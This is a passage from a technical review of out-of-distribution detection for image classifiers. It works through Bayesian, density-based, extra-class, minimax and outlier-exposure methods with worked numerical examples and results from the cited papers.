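Kristiadi and colleagues get the Gaussian from a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where the loss is flatter. This needs no retraining, and under the probit approximation it leaves the decision boundary of a two-class network unchanged. A wider prior over the weights lowers confidence on familiar inputs as well as far from the training data, so they chose the prior's width using validation images and noise.

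On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with noise images multiplied by 100, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 97.6%. The theorem covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. With noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for MNIST digits.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU features. The variance of the logit grows with the square of the factor by which the input is scaled, so its standard deviation grows no faster than its mean. They add a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, placed further and further from the data. This process has zero mean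 and a variance that grows with the cube of the scale, so the ratio of the logit's mean to its standard deviation shrinks towards zero. Using a multiclass probit approximation and a linear approximation to the network, they prove that the probability of each of C classes then tends to 1/C.

The next table continues the two-class example, with an added variance of 0.001 times the cube of the scale in the last column.

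| Scale | One value per weight | Gaussian over weights | Gaussian plus cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The extra variance is negligible near the training data by design, so the basic version has little effect there. To improve detection of more realistic inputs, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the Gaussian process to the hidden layers, though the theorem doesn't guarantee the resulting gains. This cut the average FPR95 from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10, or to 24.2% when they tuned the method on noise images.

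### Density models that force a uniform limit

A more direct approach is to estimate whether the input is in-distribution and use the answer to mix the classifier's prediction with a uniform one. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, use

p(y | x) = q(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

where K is the number of classes and q(x) is the estimated probability that x is in-distribution. They fit one density to the training data and another to a large collection of other images. If both sources are equally likely, q is the first density divided by the sum of the two.

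Each density is a mixture of Gaussians, and the proof requires every Gaussian in the outlier density to be wider than every Gaussian in the training density. Far from the training data, the training density therefore shrinks faster than the outlier density, so q tends to zero and the prediction approaches uniform, however confident the classifier is.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the training density be a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the outlier density one with standard deviation 2, both centred at zero. At distances of 0, 2 and 4 from the centre, q is 0.67, 0.31 and 0.005. If the classifier is certain of one of ten classes, the final confidence is 0.70, 0.38 and 0.10. (The low confidence at the centre is a result of using one dimension. With thousands of pixels, the narrower density can be larger by an enormous factor near the data.)

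For any chosen ε, the theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K. A second result bounds the confidence over a ball around a given input. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images and computed balls around them within which their own method could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform probability, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched the same balls for inputs on which other methods were more confident than on a typical familiar image. For ordinary networks, deep ensembles and outlier exposure, they found such inputs in every ball on all five datasets.

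Densities over features can also be used to prove that confidence falls far from the data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on an earlier theorem about evidential networks that calculate their evidence from such a density. The theorem assumes that the rows of V are linearly independent in every region, which is a stronger condition than having no identical rows. Then, as an input is scaled up, its features almost always move off to infinity, where the density and the evidence fall to zero.

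### An extra class that outgrows the others

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for a single network without a density model or a distribution over weights. Its method, PreLoad, adds a class for OOD inputs, whose logit is a bias plus a positively weighted sum of the squared features. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the squared terms eventually overtake them as the features grow.

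For any network with this extra class, it has been proved that no original class can approach certainty as the input grows. For ReLU networks, it has also been proved that the extra class has the highest probability for almost every input, provided the features keep growing. The extra class leaves the ratios between the original classes' probabilities unchanged, so the prediction does not become uniform over those classes, and dropping the extra class and rescaling the others would bring the overconfidence back.

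The extra class may also become the most probable only very far from the data. Suppose one feature g equals 0.1 times the scale, the two ordinary logits are g and 0, and the extra logit is 0.1g² − 5. At scale 10 the extra class has a probability of 0.002, as it should for a familiar input. At scale 200 it has nearly all the probability. But at scale 100 the logits are 10, 0 and 5, and the network gives an ordinary class a probability of 0.993. Both theorems still hold, since they describe only the limit. Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on auxiliary outliers so that it also gets high probability on inputs closer to the data.

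### Layer normalisation bounds the output

The original theorem doesn't apply to some common architectures, even without a repair. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, which removes their overall size. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits of a network with layer normalisation therefore stay bounded, so confidence can't approach 1 in the limit. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits, because it uses averages from the training data and a distant input can still produce huge activations.

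A bounded logit can still be large. If the gap between two classes levels off at 10, confidence levels off at 0.99995.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. The expected prediction of such a network is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training points. Without layer normalisation, these similarities can grow without limit, and some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. A single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network bounds the similarities, and therefore the expected prediction for every input. In small experiments on one-dimensional functions, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation levelled off.

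This guarantee depends on how gradient descent chooses among solutions. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, for some networks with layer normalisation, no single bound covers the outputs of all parameter settings that minimise the training loss. Their theorem concerns numerical predictions under squared error, so it tells us little about class probabilities, and it gives no reason to expect predictions to move towards uniform.

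### Inputs close to the training data

All these guarantees are weak for near-OOD inputs because they only describe behaviour in the limit. They allow any behaviour inside a bounded region, and all images lie in one. The experiments of Rashid and colleagues show that performance on far-away inputs has little to do with performance on more realistic ones. They used noise images multiplied by 10,000 as the far-away inputs and averaged results over six test sets for the more realistic ones. These are the FPR95 figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where lower is better.

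| Method | Far-away inputs | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| Density of the features | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

Outlier exposure does well on the benchmark and fails completely on far-away inputs, while feature density does the opposite. PreLoad does well on both, but on the benchmark it is no better than an extra class with an ordinary logit. Its good benchmark score therefore seems to come from training on outliers, not from the squared features that the proof relies on.

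The density model of Meinke and Hein follows the same pattern. It too trains on outliers, and it had an AUROC of 94.2% at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, against 95.3% for outlier exposure and 87.3% for an ordinary network. The theorem gives an explicit distance, but Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) acknowledge in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that mixtures of Gaussians model complex images too poorly to give guarantees for inputs close to the training data.

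Their own method, ProoD, comes closest to a guarantee for such inputs. It keeps the mixing formula but gets q from a separate network trained to tell training images from outliers. For a given image, they calculate, layer by layer, limits on the value each unit in this network could take if every pixel changed by up to a small amount. This gives an upper limit on q for the image and all those slightly changed versions of it. With ten classes and an upper limit of 0.2, the final confidence can't exceed 0.28 for any of them. The last layer of the separate network has only negative weights, so q also tends to zero far from the training data, as long as the features entering that layer keep growing.

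ProoD has to calculate the limit on q for each image. It can therefore prove that confidence on a particular picture of an unknown object will stay low under small changes, but it can't prove that confidence on another such picture will be low. If the separate network gives that other picture a q near 1, the bound on confidence is also near 1.

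## Whether a uniform prediction is the right answer to an unfamiliar input

Outlier exposure trains a network to predict the uniform distribution on outliers, and some repairs for far-away inputs make predictions approach uniform as inputs move farther from the training data. Showing that uniform is the right target requires a separate argument. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) treats prediction on unfamiliar inputs as a game against an opponent and proves that the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case loss. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) repeats the argument and qualifies when it applies.

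### The minimax argument

Suppose the training inputs all come from one region of the input space, called the domain, and the predictor knows whether each input lies inside it. Inside the domain, the network has learned the label probabilities from data. Outside it, the data don't constrain the true label probabilities, so the argument assumes they are whichever ones make the network's prediction score worst. The score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value, and it treats all classes alike. Under these assumptions, the best strategy is to predict the learned probabilities inside the domain and 1/K for each of the K classes outside it.

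For log loss, the uniform prediction over K classes has the smallest worst-case loss. Its loss is log K whichever class is correct. Any other prediction must give some class a probability below 1/K, because the probabilities sum to 1, and its loss exceeds log K if that class is correct.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the prediction q and the vector with a 1 for the correct class y and 0 elsewhere. It equals 1 + Σq_k² − 2q_y. With K classes, the sum of squares is at least 1/K and the smallest q_y is at most 1/K, so the worst-case score over labels is at least 1 + 1/K − 2/K = 1 − 1/K. The uniform prediction again achieves this bound for every label.

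The table compares the uniform prediction over ten classes with one that gives probability 0.91 to a favoured class and 0.01 to each of the others.

| Prediction | Log loss, favoured class correct | Log loss, worst case | Brier score, favoured class correct | Brier score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.91 on one class | 0.09 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1.81 |

Liu and colleagues prove the result for all separable Bregman scores, a family that includes both of these. Each score in the family comes from a curve ψ and has its own entropy, −Σψ(p_k). Their lemma relies on a theorem from Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, which links the smallest worst-case loss to the distribution with the highest entropy of the matching kind. With no other constraint, that is the uniform distribution.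 (The 2020 paper calls ψ concave, but its own examples, p log p and p², are convex. The proof needs a convex curve, since with a concave one the uniform distribution would have the lowest entropy.)

The choice of a strictly proper score matters because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the game would have many solutions under expected calibration error, a popular alternative. That error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and it is zero even for a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the class frequencies.

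Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, explains log loss with a lottery in which the gambler reinvests everything after each round. Suppose there are ten outcomes and a winning ticket pays ten times its price. Spreading the money evenly always returns the original capital. Putting 91% on one outcome and 1% on each of the others multiplies the capital by 9.1 if that outcome occurs and by 0.1 if it doesn't, so the gambler gains in the long run only if the favoured outcome occurs more than 51% of the time. Similarly, a confident prediction on unfamiliar inputs beats the uniform one if it is right often enough, and the minimax argument applies only if there is no reason to expect it to be right that often.

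### Partial knowledge of the label

Even when an input is unfamiliar, there is often some reason to favor one class over another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the uniform strategy is conservative. It assumes that the classes are semantically distinct and that the truth is always as far from the prediction as possible, as when a patient turns out to have a different cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They contrast this with a network that is trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class, and then shown a pickup truck from CIFAR-100. They write that a non-uniform prediction is sensible there but outside the scope of their analysis.

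The theorem of Grünwald and Dawid covers such cases because it allows limits on the label probabilities. Suppose the label of an unfamiliar picture is "automobile" or "truck" with a probability of at least 0.8. The minimax prediction for log loss is then 0.4 for each of these two classes and 0.025 for each of the other eight. Its worst-case expected loss is 1.47, compared with 2.30 for the uniform prediction. Minimax reasoning therefore favours a uniform prediction only when no such limits are known.

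Covariate shift is the clearest case where a uniform prediction is wrong, because a blurry dog is still a dog and the network may still recognise it. If a network is right on 60% of blurred pictures and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine classes, predicting 0.6 for its chosen class gives an expected log loss of 1.55. A uniform prediction gives 2.30 because it discards what the network has learned. This harm also appears in the lower accuracy Li and colleagues found after outlier exposure.

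Semantic shift causes a different problem, because none of the known classes is correct, so nature has no label to choose. Liu and colleagues give the example of a weather chatbot that receives requests on other subjects, which they note usually don't match any of its known intents. Yet in the game, every request has one of the known labels. Taken literally, the argument applies only to inputs that belong to a known class but about which the network learned nothing in training, a much smaller group than the inputs that benchmarks count as OOD.

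### Unequal costs

The uniform answer also depends on treating all errors alike. Suppose the loss is 10 for missing a cancer, 1 for treating a healthy patient, and 0 for a correct decision. The worst-case probability of cancer is then 1/11, where both decisions have an expected loss of 10/11. A doctor who treats with probability 10/11 limits the expected loss to 10/11 whether or not the patient has cancer. A doctor who took a uniform prediction at face value would always treat, with a worst-case loss of 1. The difference in loss is small, but the worst-case distribution is (1/11, 10/11), which is far from uniform. This agrees with the general result of Grünwald and Dawid, in which every loss function has its own entropy and its own worst-case distribution.

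They also do not recommend the minimax criterion itself, which they say has its own problems. It ignores how likely the worst case is, so it ranks the uniform prediction above one that does slightly worse in one improbable case and much better in all the others.

### Uncertain membership of the domain

In practice, it is uncertain whether an input lies inside a network's domain. Liu and colleagues' solution is the same mixture as in Meinke and Hein's density method, m · p_in + (1 − m)/K, where p_in is the learned prediction and m is the probability that the input lies inside the domain. Meinke and Hein estimate m, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that its true value is given. They say their aim is to show that a good solution has to use m, and they go on to build a network whose uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. But estimating m is the hardest part of OOD detection,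 and their argument assumes it has already been done.

The formula also needs a different justification when m is between 0 and 1. The proof adds up the losses inside and outside the domain separately, as if the network could give a different prediction in each case, but the network must give a single prediction for an input of uncertain origin. With two classes, a learned prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and m = 0.5, the mixture gives (0.7, 0.3). Its worst expected log loss is 0.82, which occurs when every outside input belongs to the less likely class. Predicting (0.5, 0.5) has a worst case of 0.69, so the mixture is not the minimax answer.

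A Bayesian argument supports the mixture. If the label probabilities outside the domain come from a prior that treats all classes alike, their average is uniform, and the mixture has the lowest expected log loss. This argument assumes symmetry between the classes instead of a worst case set by a hostile opponent.

### Bayesian predictions that are not uniform

A Bayesian need not give every class equal probability on an unfamiliar input. Before seeing any labels, a Bayesian averages the model's predictions over the prior, which gives the prior predictive distribution. If 90% of past cases belonged to one class, a reasonable prior might give that class 90% probability for an unfamiliar case too.

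Data from inside the domain can also justify confidence outside it. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a model with two hypotheses that disagree about every input. Suppose one gives class A a probability of 0.9 everywhere, the other gives it 0.1, and both are equally likely at the start. After three observations of class A, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, so the model predicts class A with a probability of about 0.90 even in regions with no data.

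D'Angelo and Henning give an example using a function known to be periodic. A Gaussian process with a prior restricted to periodic functions had a mean squared error of 0.014 on withheld test data, against 0.029 for one with a standard prior that assumes only smoothness. Away from the training data, the smoothness prior gives uncertain predictions, while the periodic prior gives confident predictions that continue the pattern. If the function is periodic, the confident predictions are better. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that knowledge which improves generalisation can make uncertainty less useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

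A defender of the uniform prediction can reply that data from inside the domain can't show whether the pattern continues outside it. If the prior is wrong there, the Bayesian will be confidently wrong, and a uniform prediction protects against that. How much protection is worthwhile depends on how far one trusts the prior, and accepting the minimax argument means not trusting the prior at all.

### Ignorance and the fair die

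Others object that no single distribution can express ignorance. A fair die and a die we know nothing about both get a uniform prediction, although we know the fair die's probabilities exactly. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) calls the first case prior indifference and the second prior ignorance. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a pack of cards in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack is 1/52, but an unknown pack may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers.

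One proposal is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of such distributions, and it gives each event a lower and an upper probability. Both probabilities of rolling a six are 1/6 for a die known to be fair, but they are 0 and 1 for a die about which nothing is known.

The uniform prediction also depends on how the classes are divided. Grünwald gives the example of one person who distinguishes three outcomes and another who can't tell the last two apart. If both make uniform predictions, the first person gives the first outcome a probability of 1/3 and the second gives it 1/2. Similarly, six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals, so a uniform prediction gives a 60% chance that an unfamiliar picture shows an animal, regardless of what is in the picture. Continuous quantities raise a similar difficulty, which *Aleatoric and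 Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains with a cube of unknown size. If the length of its side is uniform between 1 and 2, its volume is not uniform between 1 and 8, and has a 65% chance of being in the lower half of that range.

Grünwald replies that the maximum entropy distribution is a strategy for a particular game and shouldn't be read as a guess at the truth. The two people in his example are playing different games, so their answers can differ without contradiction. This reply defends the minimax argument, which doesn't assume that the labels of unfamiliar inputs are evenly distributed. It doesn't justify reading the 60% as a belief, or high entropy as a sign of unfamiliarity, since a familiar but ambiguous picture can have the same entropy.

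Another reply is that decisions often need a single distribution anyway. Manchingal and colleagues describe reducing a credal set to one distribution, its centre of mass, which is uniform for the unknown die. The set is still useful for other decisions, such as whether to collect more data. We would learn a lot about the unknown die's next roll by first rolling it a hundred times, but nothing by doing the same with the fair die.

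Probability theory can make this distinction without credal sets, by using a distribution over distributions, such as the Dirichlet distributions that evidential networks output. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) argues that the same problem then arises for the higher-level distribution, because a uniform distribution over models does not usually give a uniform distribution over their predictions.

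Credal sets have difficulties too. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which uses them, notes that a set built from several sources of evidence can grow when another source is added. If two sources put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.5 and a new one puts it at 0.9, the range widens from 0.1 to 0.5 despite the extra evidence. Manchingal and colleagues add that computing with sets can require a lot of computation and that researchers have no agreed measure for comparing them with other methods. They report that models of this kind detected OOD inputs better than Bayesian and ensemble methods on CIFAR-10. Their evidence includes one such model's low entropy on familiar images and high entropy on unfamiliar ones, so they too treat high entropy on unfamiliar inputs as desirable.

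### Rejection as the target

If the system can decline to answer, the right target may be a decision instead of a distribution. The standard rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The expected loss from choosing the most likely class is 1 minus its probability, so the system should answer only if that probability is above 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this rule for any number of classes.

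With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once we know which side of the threshold it is on. Top probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 both lead to rejection, so the prediction for an unfamiliar input doesn't have to be uniform as long as its top probability is below 0.8.

Chow's rule assumes that every input comes from the training distribution. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend it to a mixture in which a share π of inputs is OOD. Let r(x) be the chance that the best answer is wrong if x is in-distribution, and let g(x) be the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among in-distribution inputs. Rejecting an in-distribution input costs c, answering an OOD input costs a, and rejecting an OOD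 input costs b. Comparing the expected costs of answering and rejecting shows that the system should answer when

r(x) + (a − b) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) < c

With no OOD inputs, π is zero and this is Chow's rule. Now let c = 0.2, a = 1, b = 0 and π = 0.1, and take an input with r = 0.05. If the input is equally common in both distributions, the left side is 0.16 and the system should answer. If it is twice as common among OOD inputs, the higher density ratio raises the left side to 0.27 and the system should reject it, even though the classifier is still 95% confident.

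Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive an equivalent rule and show that using softmax confidence instead can work badly. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.09 cat, 0.01 dog and 0.90 something else for one picture, and 0.6 cat, 0.4 dog and 0 something else for another. A perfect classifier trained only on cats and dogs gives "cat" 0.9 for the first picture and 0.6 for the second. These probabilities are correct given that the picture shows a cat or a dog, but a confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts the first picture, which is probably neither, and rejects the second, which is certainly one or the other. They prove that this kind of disagreement with the best rule can occur at any threshold.

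The uniform prediction still has a place in this framework. Apply Chow's rule to the mixture m · p_in + (1 − m)/K, where m is now the probability that this particular input is in-distribution. One minus the top probability of the mixture is

m · r + (1 − m)(1 − 1/K)

One minus the mixture's confidence is the expected loss from answering, if answering an OOD input incurs a loss of 1 − 1/K, the same as a random guess among the K known classes. If the loss from rejecting is also the same whether or not the input is OOD, thresholding the mixture's confidence gives the best decisions. The uniform part of the prediction thus acts as a penalty for answering when the input is unfamiliar.

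That penalty may be too low. With ten classes, m = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the mixture has a top probability of 0.865, so a system with c = 0.2 answers. If the penalty for answering an OOD input is 5, the expected penalty for answering is 0.545 and the system should reject. Changing the uniform target can't fix this, because the top probability over ten classes can't fall below 0.1. Separate scores for label uncertainty and unfamiliarity avoid the problem, because the user can weight them by the real penalties. In a synthetic test by Franc and colleagues, detectors had to accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. A detector with two scores made errors on 13.3% of the in-distribution inputs it accepted, compared with 14.3% and 15.7% for two single-score detectors. A third single-score detector could not meet the limits.

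## What training on outliers with uniform labels estimates

Outlier exposure builds the uniform target into training. Writing q_k(x) for the predicted probability of class k, its loss is

loss = E_in[−log q_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log q_k(x)]

where E_in is the average over the training data, E_out is the average over the surrogates, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. Lee and colleagues proposed the second term in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2018), and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used it with large and varied collections of real images.

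### The prediction that minimises the loss

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what a perfectly trained network would predict under this loss. Take a single input x, which has density p(x | in) in the training distribution and p(x | out) in the surrogate distribution. Its contribution to the loss is

−p(x | in) Σ_k p(k | x, in) log q_k − λ p(x | out) Σ_k (1/K) log q_k

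where p(k | x, in) is the true probability of label k for an in-distribution input. Dividing by p(x | in) + λ p(x | out) doesn't change which prediction is best. Now define

m(x) = p(x | in) / (p(x | in) + λ p(x | out))

This is the probability p(in | x) that x came from the training distribution, if surrogates are λ times as common as training inputs. The contribution becomes −Σ_k t_k log q_k, with

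t_k = m · p(k | x, in) + (1 − m)/K

This is the cross-entropy between t and the prediction q. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction is t itself.

The result has the same form as the minimax rule, but outlier exposure estimates m by comparing the training data with the surrogates.

The estimate depends on the surrogates and on λ. Suppose a picture is four times as common in the training distribution as among the surrogates, and the true probability of its top label is 0.9. With ten classes and λ = 1, m is 0.8 and the confidence is 0.74. With λ = 0.5, m is 0.89 and the confidence is 0.81. These figures are probabilities of being right only if outliers are as common in use as λ implies and their labels are spread evenly over the classes. The derivation assumes this even spread, and defending that assumption would require a likelihood for the labels of outliers.

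How much the choice of λ affects detection can depend on the dataset. When Bitterwolf and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 2, the average FPR95 stayed between 14% and 16% for CIFAR-10 but fell from 52% to 33% for CIFAR-100.

### How the optimum ranks inputs

A detector based on softmax confidence uses the largest t_k as its score. If c is the largest of the true label probabilities p(k | x, in), this score is

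m(c − 1/K) + 1/K

If the unknown inputs seen in deployment come from the same distribution as the surrogates, the best possible score is m alone. The score from outlier exposure also depends on c, so it can rank two inputs in the wrong order. The table shows an example with ten classes.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in-distribution, m | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Top label probability, c | 0.5 | 1.0 |
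| Confidence after outlier exposure | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Input A could be a typical but ambiguous training picture, and input B an odd picture that would have a clear label if it were in-distribution. B is four times as likely as A to be an outlier, yet a detector that rejects low-confidence inputs rejects A before B. This error occurs because the confidence score combines doubt about the label with doubt about whether the input is an outlier.

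Predictive entropy can order A and B differently. If the rest of A's label probability belongs to a single other class, as with a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, its prediction after outlier exposure is 0.46 for each of those two classes and 0.01 for each of the other eight. A's entropy is then 1.08 and B's is 1.44, which correctly ranks B as less familiar. If the rest of A's label probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes, A's entropy is 1.88 and the order is wrong again.

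Another way to train on outliers is to give them their own class, called a *background class*. The prediction that minimises the loss gives each known class the probability m · p(k | x, in) and the background class 1 − m. One minus the background probability is therefore m, which is the best score when the surrogates match the outliers encountered in use. Many papers instead use the largest known-class probability, m · c. This score is 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B, so it makes the same error as outlier exposure.

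Spreading the background probability evenly over the known classes gives exactly the prediction of outlier exposure. This step can lose information, as Bitterwolf and colleagues show with an imaginary classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. Half the training photographs show the side of the coin that is the same in every country, so the right prediction for them is uniform over the countries. With poker chips as surrogate outliers, outlier exposure trains the classifier to make a uniform prediction for the chips too, so no score computed from the predicted probabilities can separate a chip from the common side of a coin. A background class separates them easily, because its probability is near 1 for chips and near 0 for coins.

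### Energy training

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers this *energy* by 5. Energy can therefore differ between inputs with almost the same confidence. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network had a softmax confidence of 1.00 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

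The standard cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix the energy. Energy training constrains the energy by adding two penalties, one for training inputs with energy above a chosen value e_in and one for surrogate outliers with energy below a higher value e_out. Each penalty grows with the square of the energy's distance from its threshold.

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that, for an input that could come from either distribution, the best energy is the weighted average

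E = m · e_in + (1 − m) · e_out

where this m uses the proportions of training inputs and outliers in the energy penalties. With e_in = −20 and e_out = −5, input A would have an energy of −18.5 and input B an energy of −14. Energy is a decreasing function of m, so at the optimum it ranks inputs exactly as a classifier trained to tell training data from surrogates would.

By the same theorem, the best softmax probabilities are p(k | x, in), with no uniform part. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, so the network can reach both targets at once. Energy training therefore does not inherently raise predictive entropy on outliers. A network could detect an outlier perfectly by its energy while giving one class nearly all the probability.

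### Results under the same training

These methods have different optimal scores, but they performed similarly when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them with the same architecture, data and schedule. Averaged over five combinations of training data and surrogates, FPR95 was 19.5% for outlier exposure, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training. With a background class, it was between 19.3% and 19.6%, depending on the score. It was between 18.4% and 18.9% for a network with a separate output, besides those for the known classes, for telling training data from surrogates.

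The averages hide larger differences between test sets. The next table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10 networks that used OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs, as surrogates.

| Training and score | OpenImages | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure, softmax confidence | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| Background class, its own probability | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
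| Background class, largest known-class probability | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| Energy training, energy | 1.4% | 10.4% | 65.6% |

On new images from OpenImages, the background probability was almost perfect, as the theory implies. On CIFAR-100, both the background probability and the energy were worse than the softmax confidence of an ordinary network. The surrogates did not match the unknown images well there, so estimating m accurately against the surrogates helped little. Scores that also use c did better, which suggests that the "error" in outlier exposure is useful when the surrogates are a poor match.

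Unlike the others, the energy network started from an ordinary network and was trained on outliers for only ten passes through the data. Liu and colleagues, using another set of surrogates in their 2020 comparison, had reported an FPR95 of 3.3% for energy training and 8.5% for outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the published networks from both papers on a different selection of images and found 9.0% for energy training and 8.3% for outlier exposure. The advantage of energy training therefore seems to depend on the test sets.

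The methods also differ in the data they can use. A classifier that separates training images from surrogates doesn't need class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, outlier exposure used only those images and had an FPR95 of 86.4%, while the network with a separate in-or-out output used all the training images and had 28.4%. The optimum applies to unlimited data, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that training may approach it arbitrarily slowly.

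### Familiar images among the outliers

Outlier exposure normally requires a set of surrogates that excludes the known classes. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if the set also contains familiar inputs. The method, Data-Driven Confidence Minimization, fine-tunes a trained classifier with the outlier exposure loss, using unlabelled images from the place where the system will operate as the auxiliary set. A hospital could use its own unlabelled scans, most of which might show conditions the classifier was trained to recognise.

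For a known input, the cross-entropy term raises the probability of the correct label while the uniform term lowers it. For an unknown input, only the uniform term applies. If p is the true label distribution of an input to which both terms apply, the best prediction is

(p + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

Proposition 4.1 in the paper follows from this formula. It states that the predicted confidence is never higher than the largest true label probability, so any error in the confidence is an underestimate. The proposition assumes that the network is flexible enough to reach the optimum.

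With λ = 0.5, ten classes and one certain label, the classifier assigns a confidence of (1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70 to a known input and 0.10 to an unknown one. Known images in the auxiliary set make the classifier underconfident on familiar inputs, but a threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 still separates the two groups.

The confidence of 0.70 assumes that the uniform term acts on each known input with its full weight of 0.5. If only half of the auxiliary images are known, the effective weight is 0.25 and the confidence rises to 0.82. The formula of Bitterwolf and colleagues gives the same figures if p(x | out) includes the known images. Under this formula, adding more known images changes the values of m but not how m ranks inputs, as long as some unknown images remain.

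Proposition 4.2 extends the argument to networks that come close to the optimum and to inputs near the auxiliary images. It makes four assumptions:

- Every known image in the auxiliary set is also in the training set.
- The known and unknown inputs do not overlap.
- Each known input has exactly one correct label.
- The predicted probabilities change no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes (Lipschitz continuity).

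Under these assumptions, if the loss is close enough to its minimum, every input within some distance δ of a known example gets a higher confidence than every input within δ of an unknown auxiliary example.

The proof starts by writing the excess loss as an average divergence between the best predictions and the actual ones. If the average over N examples is tiny, the divergence can't be large for any one of them. By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence means a small difference in probability, which keeps known examples near 0.70 and unknown ones near 0.10. Because the predictions can change only so fast, the separation also holds for nearby inputs.

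The conditions are hard to meet. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the excess loss must be on the order of 0.1/N, or about 0.00002 for 5,000 images. The distance δ may also need to be very small. For example, it must be less than 0.03 if the confidence gap is 0.6 and probabilities can change by up to 10 per unit of distance. The first assumption also doesn't match the intended use, because new unlabelled scans of known conditions are not copies of the training scans. Only the uniform term acts directly on those new scans, and the cross-entropy term affects them through generalisation.

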